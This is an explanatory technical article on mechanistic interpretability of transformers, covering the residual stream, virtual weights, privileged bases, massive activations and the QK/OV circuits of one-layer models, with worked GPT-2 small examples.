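# The mathematical framework of transformer circuits and the residual stream

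## What a transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors and moves information between those vectors through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, with an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to produce the translation. Many later language models keep only the decoder. A decoder-only model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. To generate a longer passage, a program picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again.

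The numbers inside a transformer, called its weights, are learned in training rather than written by hand, so a developer can have a working model and still not know how it arrives at a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out from the weights and the intermediate values. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed a way to do this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Their method starts by using algebra to rewrite the transformer's computation as a sum of parts that a person can study separately. Following the algebra requires vectors, matrices and a few nonlinear functions, all of which appear when a small model processes a short prompt.

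### From text to vectors

GPT-2 small, the smallest of four models that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient model for the purpose. It has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). It is tiny by current standards, but interpretability researchers know it well and still study it, as in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026).

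A tokenizer first splits a prompt into tokens, the units that the model works with. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible byte values and merges sequences that often occur together, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word becomes several. Its full vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. It splits the prompt "Hello world" into "Hello" and " world", with the space belonging to the second token. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, their numbers in the vocabulary are 15496 and 995. "Hello" with a space in front of it is a separate token, number 18435, and the model has to learn any similarity between the two versions of "Hello" during training.

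The model next embeds the tokens. The embedding matrix W_E has 768 rows and one column per token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the columns for "Hello" and " world". It adds to each a second vector that depends only on the position (first, second and so on, up to 1,024), because attention by itself does not take order into account. The two sums, x_1 and x_2, are the starting values of the residual stream, which is the vector kept at each token position. This vector equals its starting value plus everything the layers so far have added.

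### Inside an attention head

Each of the 12 layers consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer ("multilayer perceptron"). Both start from a normalized copy of the residual vector and add their result to the original. Layer normalization is the function

```
LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β
```

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's 768 entries, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ and β are vectors fixed in training. Vaswani and colleagues had placed the normalization after each addition, which rescales the running total itself at every step. Radford and colleagues moved it to the input of each attention and MLP layer. The total then stays a plain sum from the first layer to the last, and the framework of 2021 depends on this.

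An attention layer in GPT-2 small contains 12 heads. Each head has four matrices of its own and works in vectors of 64 numbers. With x_i now standing for the normalized vector at position i, a head computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

```
q_i = W_Q x_i      k_i = W_K x_i      v_i = W_V x_i
```

The score for the query at position i and the key at position j is their dot product divided by 8, the square root of their dimension, 64. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because dot products grow with the dimension. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance 64, so its typical size is about 8. Scores much larger than 1 make the gradients of the next step, a softmax, almost vanish, which hinders training.

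That next step is the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that sum to one. Before softmax, the causal mask sets every score for a later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero, so no position can draw on tokens that come after it. In the two-token prompt, "Hello" can only attend to itself, so that weight is 1 whatever the score. Suppose, for illustration, that the score for " world" is 2 towards "Hello" and 0 towards itself. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. These weights form the attention pattern A, in which A[i,j] is how much destination token i attends to source token j.

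The head then mixes the values according to the pattern and maps the mixture back to 768 numbers:

```
r_i = Σ_j A[i,j] v_j          h_i = W_O r_i
```

For " world" the mixture is 0.88 times the value vector of "Hello" plus 0.12 times its own. Since W_V and W_O are both linear, Elhage and colleagues merge them into one matrix, and do the same with the query and key matrices:

```
W_QK = W_Q^T W_K              A[i,j] = softmax over j ≤ i of ( x_i^T W_QK x_j / 8 )
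W_OV = W_O W_V                h_i    = Σ_j A[i,j] W_OV x_j
```

This rewriting leaves the output unchanged but replaces the separate queries, keys and values with two matrices per head. One determines where the head attends and the other determines what it passes on (the basis of the QK and OV circuits). Both are 768 by 768, but each is a product that passes through only 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most 64. Running the model this way would be very inefficient, but this form is meant for interpreting the weights.

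### Why the heads of a layer simply add up

Textbook descriptions of attention combine the heads differently. Vaswani and colleagues stack the result vectors r of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by a single large output matrix. It looks as if that matrix blends the heads together. A small case with two heads of width 2 and a residual stream of width 4 shows that it does not. Let the results at some position be (1, 2) for head 1 and (3, −1) for head 2, and let the large matrix be

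```
          head 1     head 2
           1  0   |   2  0
           0  1   |   0  1
           1  1   |   0  0
           0  0   |   1  1
```

Multiplying it by the stacked vector (1, 2, 3, −1) gives (7, 1, 3, 2). If we cut the matrix along the bar, the left half times (1, 2) is (1, 2, 3, 0) and the right half times (3, −1) is (6, −1, 0, 2), which also sum to (7, 1, 3, 2). The two methods always agree because each column of the large matrix multiplies exactly one entry of the stacked vector, and each entry belongs to one head. A head's columns are therefore its own W_O, and the layer's output is the sum of the separate head outputs. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones.

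Heads in the same layer compute their outputs independently. They start from the same residual vectors, none of them uses another's output, and their outputs are added together. Their effects on the final prediction may still depend on each other. Two heads may supply the same information, so that removing either one changes little, and later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs.

### The MLP layer and the prediction

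Attention is the only operation in the model that moves information between positions. The MLP layer works on each position separately:

```
MLP(x) = W_out g( W_in x )
```

The matrix W_in maps the vector, again normalized, to 3,072 numbers, the function g acts on each of them, and W_out maps the result back to 768. The 3,072 hidden units are the layer's neurons. In GPT-2, g is GELU, a smooth variant of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because g is not linear, W_out and W_in cannot be merged into one matrix as W_O and W_V were.

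With H for the set of heads in a layer, one full layer is two additions:

```
x_mid = x + Σ_{h in H} h( LN(x) )
x_new = x_mid + MLP( LN(x_mid) )
```

After twelve layers, the vector at each position is the sum of its embedding, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 MLP layers. The model normalizes this vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. The resulting 50,257 numbers are the logits, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the two values are. The vector at " world" gives the prediction for the third token. The vector at "Hello" gives a prediction for the second token, which is useful in training, where the true second token is known, but text generation doesn't use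 it.

### Notation and sizes

Vectors are columns throughout this report, so matrices act from the left and the first one applied is furthest right. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives pseudocode for the whole forward pass in this convention. Others, including Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of every product, so W_OV appears as W_V W_O. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) warn in *Formulation*, a set of course notes on the primer and the 2021 framework, that mathematicians find the primer's row vectors confusing.

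| Symbol | Meaning | Size in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| x_i | residual vector at position i | 768 |
| W_E | embedding | 768 × 50,257 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | query, key and value matrices of one head | 64 × 768 each |
| W_O | output matrix of one head | 768 × 64 |
| W_QK, W_OV | merged matrices of one head | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 |
| A | attention pattern of one head | n × n for n tokens |
| W_in, W_out | MLP matrices of one layer | 3,072 × 768 and 768 × 3,072 |
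| W_U | unembedding | 50,257 × 768 |

By default, Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 ties W_U to W_E, so W_U is the transpose of W_E. The embedding has about 38.6 million weights, the attention matrices 28.3 million and the MLP matrices 56.6 million. Position vectors and smaller items bring the total to about 124 million. (The GPT-2 paper gives 117 million, an error that OpenAI later acknowledged.) The MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in the attention and MLP layers, so a method that leaves them out omits most of those weights.

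### Reverse engineering, and the framework of 2021

Elhage and colleagues compare their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled binary. For a transformer, the binary is the list of weights. The source code would be a description of the steps by which the model gets from prompt to prediction, detailed enough to identify which weights carry out each step, rather than a statistical summary of the model's behaviour. Developers keep discovering capabilities and faults in models years after training them, and the researchers hope that such a description might reveal some of these earlier.

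Four terms recur in this work. A circuit is a group of components, and the weights connecting them, that carries out one identifiable part of the computation. A feature is a direction in activation space (the space of the model's intermediate vectors) that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as "this text is French". Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input, to see what changes. In the two-head example above, replacing head 2's output with zero leaves (1, 2, 3, 0), and head 1's contribution stays the same because the layer's output is a sum.

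The 2021 paper studied transformers simpler than GPT-2. They had at most two layers, when GPT-3 already had 96, and the paper simplified them in several other ways. One was to drop biases, the constant vectors that GPT-2 adds after most of its matrix multiplications. This loses no generality in principle, because if one entry of x always equals 1, an extra column in the matrix reproduces the bias exactly. Many newer models have few biases anyway, and Ferrando and colleagues name Llama, PaLM and OLMo as examples.

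Omitting layer normalization is a less harmless simplification. The small models had it, but the equations leave it out because all of it can be merged into neighbouring weights except the division by σ, which varies with the input.

Leaving out the MLP layers is a bigger change, because it alters the model itself and not just its description. Elhage and colleagues trained attention-only transformers for their analysis. They acknowledge that they had made much less progress on MLP layers and call the omission a major weakness of their work. They estimate that attention circuits alone would explain less than a third of a standard model's parameters, because many attention heads exchange information with MLP layers and cannot be understood without them.

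*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* says that most of its mathematical observations "aren't in themselves novel". The closest precursor it names, *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), appeared nine months earlier. That paper writes an attention layer as a sum over heads, then substitutes each layer's formula into the next until the output is a sum over paths, each running through at most one head per layer. In every term, the mixing between tokens depends on the input, while the product of weight matrices is fixed.

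Dong and colleagues used this sum to prove that a stack of attention layers, without MLP layers and without adding each layer's input back to its output, drives the vectors at all positions towards the same value, at a rate doubly exponential in depth. They were studying what such networks can express, so they only needed to bound the size of the terms. Elhage and colleagues tried to interpret the same terms in trained models, and they claim this use of the mathematics as their contribution.

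## The residual stream as a shared channel

A transformer's components affect one another only through the residual stream. If x^(0) is a token's embedding plus its position vector, the stream at that token after layer l is

```
x^(l) = x^(0) + Σ_{k=1..l} ( Σ_{h in H_k} h^(k) + MLP^(k) )
```

where H_k is the set of heads in layer k, and h^(k) and MLP^(k) are the vectors that the heads and the MLP layer add at that token. After the last layer of GPT-2 small the sum has 157 terms, counting the starting vector. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. In their terms, a component "reads" the stream when it multiplies it by an input matrix and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

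Components read from the residual stream linearly, so applying an input matrix W_I to the whole sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. A component's input is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution from each earlier component, except that layer normalization divides them all by the same scale σ. But the contributions are not independent. Each output depends on the stream before it, so changing an early term also changes later ones.

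### Virtual weights

A component writes W_O r to the residual stream, where r is the result of its internal computation (64 numbers for a head in GPT-2 small, 3,072 for an MLP layer). A later component that reads with W_I receives W_I W_O r from it. Elhage and colleagues call the product W_I W_O "virtual weights" because it connects the two components as a real weight matrix would, however many layers lie between them.

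Take a stream of width 4, a component A that writes to it, and two later components B and C that read from it:

```
A writes (W_O)      B reads (W_I)       C reads (W_I)
   1  0
   1  0              1  1  0  0          1 −1  0  0
   0  1              0  0  1 −1          0  0  1 −1
   0  1

                    W_I W_O for B       W_I W_O for C
                     2  0                0  0
                     0  0                0  0
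```

Suppose the stream holds (1, 0, 2, 0) and A computes (3, 5). A then adds (3, 3, 5, 5) to the stream, which becomes (4, 3, 7, 5). B reads (7, 2), of which (6, 0) comes from A and (1, 2) was there before. C reads (1, 2), the same as it would have read without A. A and C both use all four coordinates, but nothing passes from A to C because A writes to a subspace orthogonal to the one C reads.

An attention head has three input matrices, so an earlier component connects to it through three sets of virtual weights, W_Q W_O, W_K W_O and W_V W_O. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) treats them as separate pathways. It also notes that virtual weights describe only the stream between a write and a read. They don't cover the softmax or the MLP's activation function, which are inside the components, and they require that nothing nonlinear act on the stream in between.

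### Bandwidth and deletion

Each head in GPT-2 small writes to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The twelve heads of one layer could therefore write to separate subspaces, but these would fill the stream. Across all layers, the heads and neurons produce 46,080 numbers per token, 60 times the width of the stream.

Elhage and colleagues make a similar count for a 50-layer model. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 there are 100 neurons per stream dimension in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later ones. The messages between the earlier and later neurons have to overlap. This is a major reason the 2021 paper tries to separate the messages with virtual weights instead of interpreting the stream directly.

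Elhage and colleagues analyzed token embeddings and unembeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In wide models, both lay mostly in a small share of the dimensions, with some directions shared and others used by only one. This leaves most of the residual stream free for what the layers write.

A component can also free up space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and in heads that mostly attend to the present token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV. They cautioned that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

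*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) gives a much clearer case, in a four-layer model called GELU-4L. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote against the output of one head in layer 0, and together they removed 90.7% of it. When the researchers kept that output out of the values that the six heads read, the median effect fell to nearly zero. So the heads were responding to the earlier output, and did not merely happen to write in the opposite direction. (Such deletion can mislead a method that credits each component with its direct effect on the logits, hence the title.)

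It is harder to say how common deletion is in larger models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. The median cosine similarity was positive in early and middle layers and negative in late ones, which suggests that late neurons tend to weaken the directions they detect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured activations instead and found nearly the opposite. In Llama 3.1 70B, the earliest layers strengthened the current stream, the rest of the first half mostly wrote against it, and the second half wrote along with it.

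The two results can both be right. Gerstner and Schütze's median counts every neuron equally, whether or not it is active, while Csordás and colleagues compared the entire output of a layer, including attention, with the entire stream. They also note that their measure misses new features if a layer writes them while erasing others. Unlike the GELU-4L experiment, neither study tracks a particular piece of information from when it is written to when it is deleted.

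### Why the coordinates should not matter

Let R be any rotation of the 768-dimensional space, so that R^T R is the identity. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R from the left, and every matrix that reads from it by R^T from the right:

```
W_E → R W_E      W_O → R W_O      W_I → W_I R^T      W_U → W_U R^T
```

The stream is now Rx instead of x. Each component reads W_I R^T R x = W_I x, the same numbers as before, so its internal computation is the same and its output is the old one rotated by R. The logits do not change either, and neither do the virtual weights, since W_I R^T R W_O = W_I W_O. (GPT-2's position vectors and output biases also need the factor R.)

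If the residual stream is rotated and the weights that read from and write to it are adjusted to match, every coordinate changes but the model computes the same function. The architecture therefore gives no single coordinate a meaning of its own, and Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no "privileged basis". MLP neurons do have one, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. In a stream with 768 coordinates, a feature of size 1 that points in a random direction should spread over all of them, with a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.036, in each.

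Layer normalization slightly breaks the symmetry because it subtracts the mean over coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, ..., 1), and applies a separate learned scale to each coordinate.

### Outlier coordinates

Trained models nevertheless have special coordinates. Tim Dettmers found some in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6 somewhere in the test data.

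They also measured kurtosis, which requires no threshold. Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. The entries of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, behave like draws from a normal distribution. If no coordinate is special, the entries of a residual vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. In the model's residual vectors, the kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the same vectors at random.

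To test whether layer normalization caused the outliers, the researchers replaced it with a version that treats all rotations alike, and the outliers remained. They also considered rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which shows that its computation didn't depend on particular coordinates. The researchers then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the components, and these models learned as well as the original. With one rotation for all components, the outliers disappeared from the stream but appeared in the rotated coordinates in which the components did their computation. With a different rotation for every read and write, the outliers almost vanished.

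This left the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training. Adam, the usual choice, scales the update to each weight by a running record of that weight's gradients, so a rotation of the weights changes how they train. The 2023 study identified Adam as the cause only provisionally. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, then tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which a rotation does not affect. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence for one small model, but Caples and Neuhaus leave open how exactly Adam pushes features towards the coordinate axes.

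This doesn't refute the derivation. A rotated copy of a trained model still makes the same predictions, though its outliers are spread over all coordinates. The architecture allows all these copies equally, but training with Adam favours some of them.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly vary with the input. Sun and colleagues conclude that these activations act as indispensable bias terms and draw attention to their tokens, which researchers call "attention sinks".

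*House of Cards* (2024) traced the origin of massive activations to the intermediate values of an early MLP layer. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the trigger to a single input coordinate of that layer, fixed for each model. When that coordinate's value is extreme enough, the layer's output is close to a mixture of a few columns of its output matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

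Large values do little harm when the model runs, because every component reads a normalized copy of the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that they matter much more for the gradients in training. They can also overflow the number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-3's massive activations exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500, and produced infinite values.

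For interpretability, the main risk of massive activations is that they distort measurements. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that they can account for most of a vector's length but add little variance, because they are nearly constant. Two residual vectors that both contain them can have a cosine similarity close to 1 even if their other components differ. Subtracting the average over comparable tokens before measuring avoids most of this distortion.

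### Growth of the norm

The stream also gets longer from layer to layer. When a component adds c to x, the squared length becomes

```
|x + c|² = |x|² + |c|² + 2 x·c
```

When a layer adds its output c to the residual stream x, the squared norm of the stream becomes |x|² + |c|² + 2x·c. The norm therefore grows unless c points against x strongly enough for the last term to outweigh |c|². *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that successive outputs are unlikely to do this consistently in a high-dimensional space. In its experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design that prevents the growth.

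*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case, in which the vectors being added are independent, random and of length 1. The sum of L such vectors has an expected squared length of L, so its length is about √L. If GPT-2 small's starting vector and 24 layer outputs were such vectors, their sum would have a length of about 5. A further output of length 1 would be a fifth as long as the stream, so a layer has to produce a much longer output to overwrite what is there.

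Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B grew faster than the outputs of its layers. Relative to the stream, the outputs stayed about the same size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. A likely reason is weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. The stream's growth also weakens early outputs. They stay in the sum, but normalization divides them by ever larger numbers before later components read them.

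Some new designs counter the growth in the stream's scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the stream by the square root of the number of outputs in it, which keeps its scale roughly constant if the outputs are orthogonal. Virtual weights keep their meaning because all the outputs are divided by the same factor, which cancels when a component normalizes its input. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists other methods, which rescale the inputs or outputs of each layer or replace the stream with several parallel ones.

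### Virtual weights between features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so virtual weights between neurons can be hard to interpret. Researchers now often compute them between learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct each of a model's activation vectors from a few features in a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder vector, which reads the stream and determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction, scaled by that activity. A transcoder has the same two parts, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer.

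The virtual weight V_st from a feature s to a later feature t is the dot product of s's decoder vector and t's encoder vector. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) computed these weights for transcoders whose features each write to several layers, so it summed s's decoder vectors for all the layers before t reads from the residual stream.

The difficulty is interference. There are far more features than dimensions, so their vectors can't all be orthogonal, and unrelated features end up with nonzero weights between them. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights in *Circuit Tracing* made no apparent sense. Its correction multiplies each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

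```
TWERA_st = V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]
```

Here a_s and a_t are the features' activations, and E is the average over a large body of text. With this correction, more of the top connections made sense. But some tiny virtual weights also received high scores, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the result depends on the choice of text and is no longer purely a property of the weights. The correction also handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably switches another off is never active together with it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) similarly multiplies shared activity by overlap, but for components of the weight matrices.

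In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the problem in full for a one-layer model. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least estimated effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.3. Yet nearly half of the weights in a random sample helped on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a very small model. Turner and colleagues suspect that progress will require better features more than better ways of filtering weights.

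Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid part of this problem by connecting features to the model's matrices. They multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding to see which tokens activate it, and its decoder vector by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes. They also multiply the decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder vectors of early features often matched a coherent group of input tokens. Few decoder vectors in early layers matched a coherent group of output tokens, but over half did in the last layer.

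Liu and Deng checked these readings by ablation. Removing a feature with a coherent group of output tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of the same size. Removing a feature that the weights linked to a particular head also changed that head's attention far more than removing its controls did. They ran each test on the prompt that activated the feature most strongly, so the results show what a feature can do at full strength but are weaker evidence of its role in ordinary text.

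## Models with no attention layer or one, written as sums of paths

The smallest transformer that Elhage and colleagues analyze has no layers at all. It embeds a token and unembeds it straight away. Let t be the token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's own entry and a 0 in the other 50,256. The logits are then

```
T = W_U W_E t
```

Multiplying by t selects one column of the matrix W_U W_E. The model is therefore a lookup table with a column for each possible current token and a row for each possible next token. It doesn't move information between positions, so earlier tokens don't affect the prediction.

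### Why the table fills with bigram statistics

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. Let P(a) be the frequency of token a in the training text, P(b|a) the share of its occurrences that b follows, and p(b|a) the probability that the model gives to b after a. The training loss is the average of −log p over the true next tokens:

```
loss = − Σ_a P(a) Σ_b P(b|a) log p(b|a)
```

For each a, the inner sum makes the loss smallest when p(b|a) equals P(b|a). Softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so the ideal table is

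```
(W_U W_E)[b,a] = log P(b|a) + c_a
```

with any constant c_a for each column. Suppose that " Obama" follows " Barack" in 90% of cases and " H" follows it in 5%. The two logits in that column should then differ by log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9.

A model as wide as GPT-2 small can only approximate this ideal. The table has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 768 because everything passes through the residual stream. Training therefore trades off errors across the table, and the factor P(a) makes errors on common tokens add more to the loss than errors on rare ones. Elhage and colleagues point to a parallel in a 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg, who showed that many early word embeddings amount to factorizations of a log-likelihood matrix.

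In a useful model, the unembedding W_U does not undo the embedding W_E, despite its name. If it did, W_U W_E would be close to the identity matrix, and the model would predict that every token repeats itself. A token needs one vector for when it has just been read and another for when it is a candidate for the next position.

If a model ties its weights, as GPT-2 does, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so W_U W_E is symmetric (leaving layer normalization aside). The direct path then gives " Obama" after " Barack" the same logit as " Barack" after " Obama". Text isn't symmetric in this way, so a model with tied weights has to learn word order in its layers.

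### The direct path in larger models

The product W_U W_E appears in the expansion of every transformer, as the path that goes directly from the embedding to the unembedding. It can only affect bigram statistics. Other paths affect them too, so there is no reason to expect the direct path in a larger model to match the whole bigram table. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often represents bigrams that more general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

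In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open research models, for the smallest set of weights that predicts like a bigram model. They froze each trained model, gave every weight in those layers a mask value between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to reproduce bigram probabilities, with a penalty that pushed as many masks as possible to 0. The match stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In GPT-2 small, the best subnetwork's surprisals (negative log-probabilities) had a correlation of 0.979 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.624 for the full model.

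The masks did not cover the embedding and unembedding, so every subnetwork kept its direct path. The match still improved as the masks kept more weights, so the direct path evidently wasn't enough. The first MLP layer held the largest share of the kept weights. Much of the bigram table therefore seems to lie on the path from the embedding through the first MLP layer to the unembedding, a path that an attention-only model doesn't have.

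The activations in the residual stream fit this account. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to the original embeddings and to the final vectors, and measured how far each map rotates its input. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation to the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final vectors from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. A single layer thus makes a large part of the change from representing the current token to representing the next.

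Deleting the bigram subnetwork harmed a model about as much as deleting a slightly larger subnetwork optimized to preserve the full model's predictions. Deleting a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect. The location of the weights is less certain than their importance, because the masks also favoured the first MLP layer in a randomly initialized model, though the match there was worse. Some of the concentration in that layer may come from the search method, and Chang and Bergen suggest that larger gradients in early layers might explain it.

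### Expanding the one-layer model

Now add one attention layer. At position i, the residual stream starts as the embedding of token t_i, and each head h adds its output. The last step multiplies the result by W_U:

```
x_i^(0) = W_E t_i
x_i^(1) = x_i^(0) + Σ_h Σ_j A^h[i,j] W_OV^h x_j^(0)
T_i     = W_U x_i^(1)
```

Substituting the first line into the second and the second into the third gives

```
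T_i = W_U W_E t_i  +  Σ_h Σ_j A^h[i,j] ( W_U W_OV^h W_E ) t_j
```

The first term is the direct path. Each other term is a path from a token's embedding through one head to the logits, so a model with 12 heads has 13 paths. In the two-token prompt "Hello world", a head that attends from " world" with weights of 0.88 and 0.12 adds to the logits 0.88 times the "Hello" column of its matrix W_U W_OV W_E and 0.12 times the " world" column.

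Elhage and colleagues write the same calculation for all positions at once with tensor products. The expression A ⊗ W describes two independent operations on a set of vectors, one per position: A mixes the vectors across positions and W transforms each of them. Two such expressions multiply part by part, so (A ⊗ W)(B ⊗ V) = AB ⊗ WV. Written with one factor per stage, the model is

```
T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)
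```

where Id is the identity and the product acts on all the one-hot tokens. Multiplying out the brackets gives

```
T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E  +  Σ_h A^h ⊗ ( W_U W_OV^h W_E )
```

This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per stage into a sum with one term per path. The first term contains the identity, so the direct path moves no information between positions. The paths' contributions add in the logits, so their effects on relative probabilities multiply.

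Layer normalization is easy to handle at the input of a single attention layer because each token always has the same embedding, so one can normalize the columns of W_E in advance. The normalization before the unembedding still rescales all the paths at a position by a common factor. Position vectors would add more terms, but the 2021 models avoid most of these terms by adding position information only where a head computes its queries and keys.

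### QK and OV circuits

The attention pattern A^h also depends on the tokens. Substituting x = W_E t into the formula for attention gives

```
A^h[i,j] = softmax over j ≤ i of ( t_i^T ( W_E^T W_QK^h W_E ) t_j / 8 )
```

Each head in a one-layer model therefore comes down to two tables that both range over the vocabulary:

| | Matrix | Meaning of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | W_E^T W_QK W_E | score for attending from present token b to earlier token a |
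| OV circuit | W_U W_OV W_E | change in the logit of next token c under full attention to a |

The same names also apply to the unexpanded matrices W_QK and W_OV, which are the forms that matter in deeper models, where heads read more than embeddings. A source token has the same effect on the logits for every destination token that attends to it equally strongly, so one can study the two circuits separately. If one records the attention patterns and holds them fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

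The four matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O only matter through these products. Let M be any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, and write M^-T for the inverse of its transpose. The following changes alter every query, key, value and result vector:

```
W_Q → M W_Q      W_K → M^-T W_K      so  W_Q^T W_K  →  W_Q^T M^T M^-T W_K  =  W_Q^T W_K
W_V → M W_V      W_O → W_O M^-1      so  W_O W_V    →  W_O M^-1 M W_V      =  W_O W_V
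```

Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix M and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the scores and outputs exactly the same. For example, M could double all queries while its inverse transpose halves all keys. An individual coordinate of a query or key therefore has no fixed meaning, and a different choice of M could remove a pattern that a researcher finds in the 17th coordinate of a key.

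The expanded versions of the 768 × 768 matrices W_QK and W_OV each have 50,257² entries, about 2.5 billion, but their rank is still at most 64. Each can therefore be stored as two factors with 50,257 × 64 numbers each, 6.4 million in total, instead of as a full table. A computer can calculate the column for one token from these factors with about 3 million multiplications.

### Reading the circuits as skip-trigrams

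A QK entry connects an earlier token with the present one, and an OV entry connects that earlier token with the next one. Together they form a three-token pattern with a gap after the first token, which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". On this reading, a one-layer attention-only transformer combines a bigram model with several skip-trigram models. To find examples, the researchers chose an earlier token and looked up the present tokens with the largest QK entries for it and the next tokens with the largest OV entries.

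Large QK entries can be misleading because softmax only compares scores within a single destination token. Suppose "in" has a score of 6 towards "keep" and 5 towards each of ten other tokens, after the division by 8. It then gives "keep" a weight of about 0.21. If "at" has a score of only 3 towards "keep" but 0 towards the other ten, it gives "keep" a weight of about 0.67. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalize scores for comparison between destination tokens.

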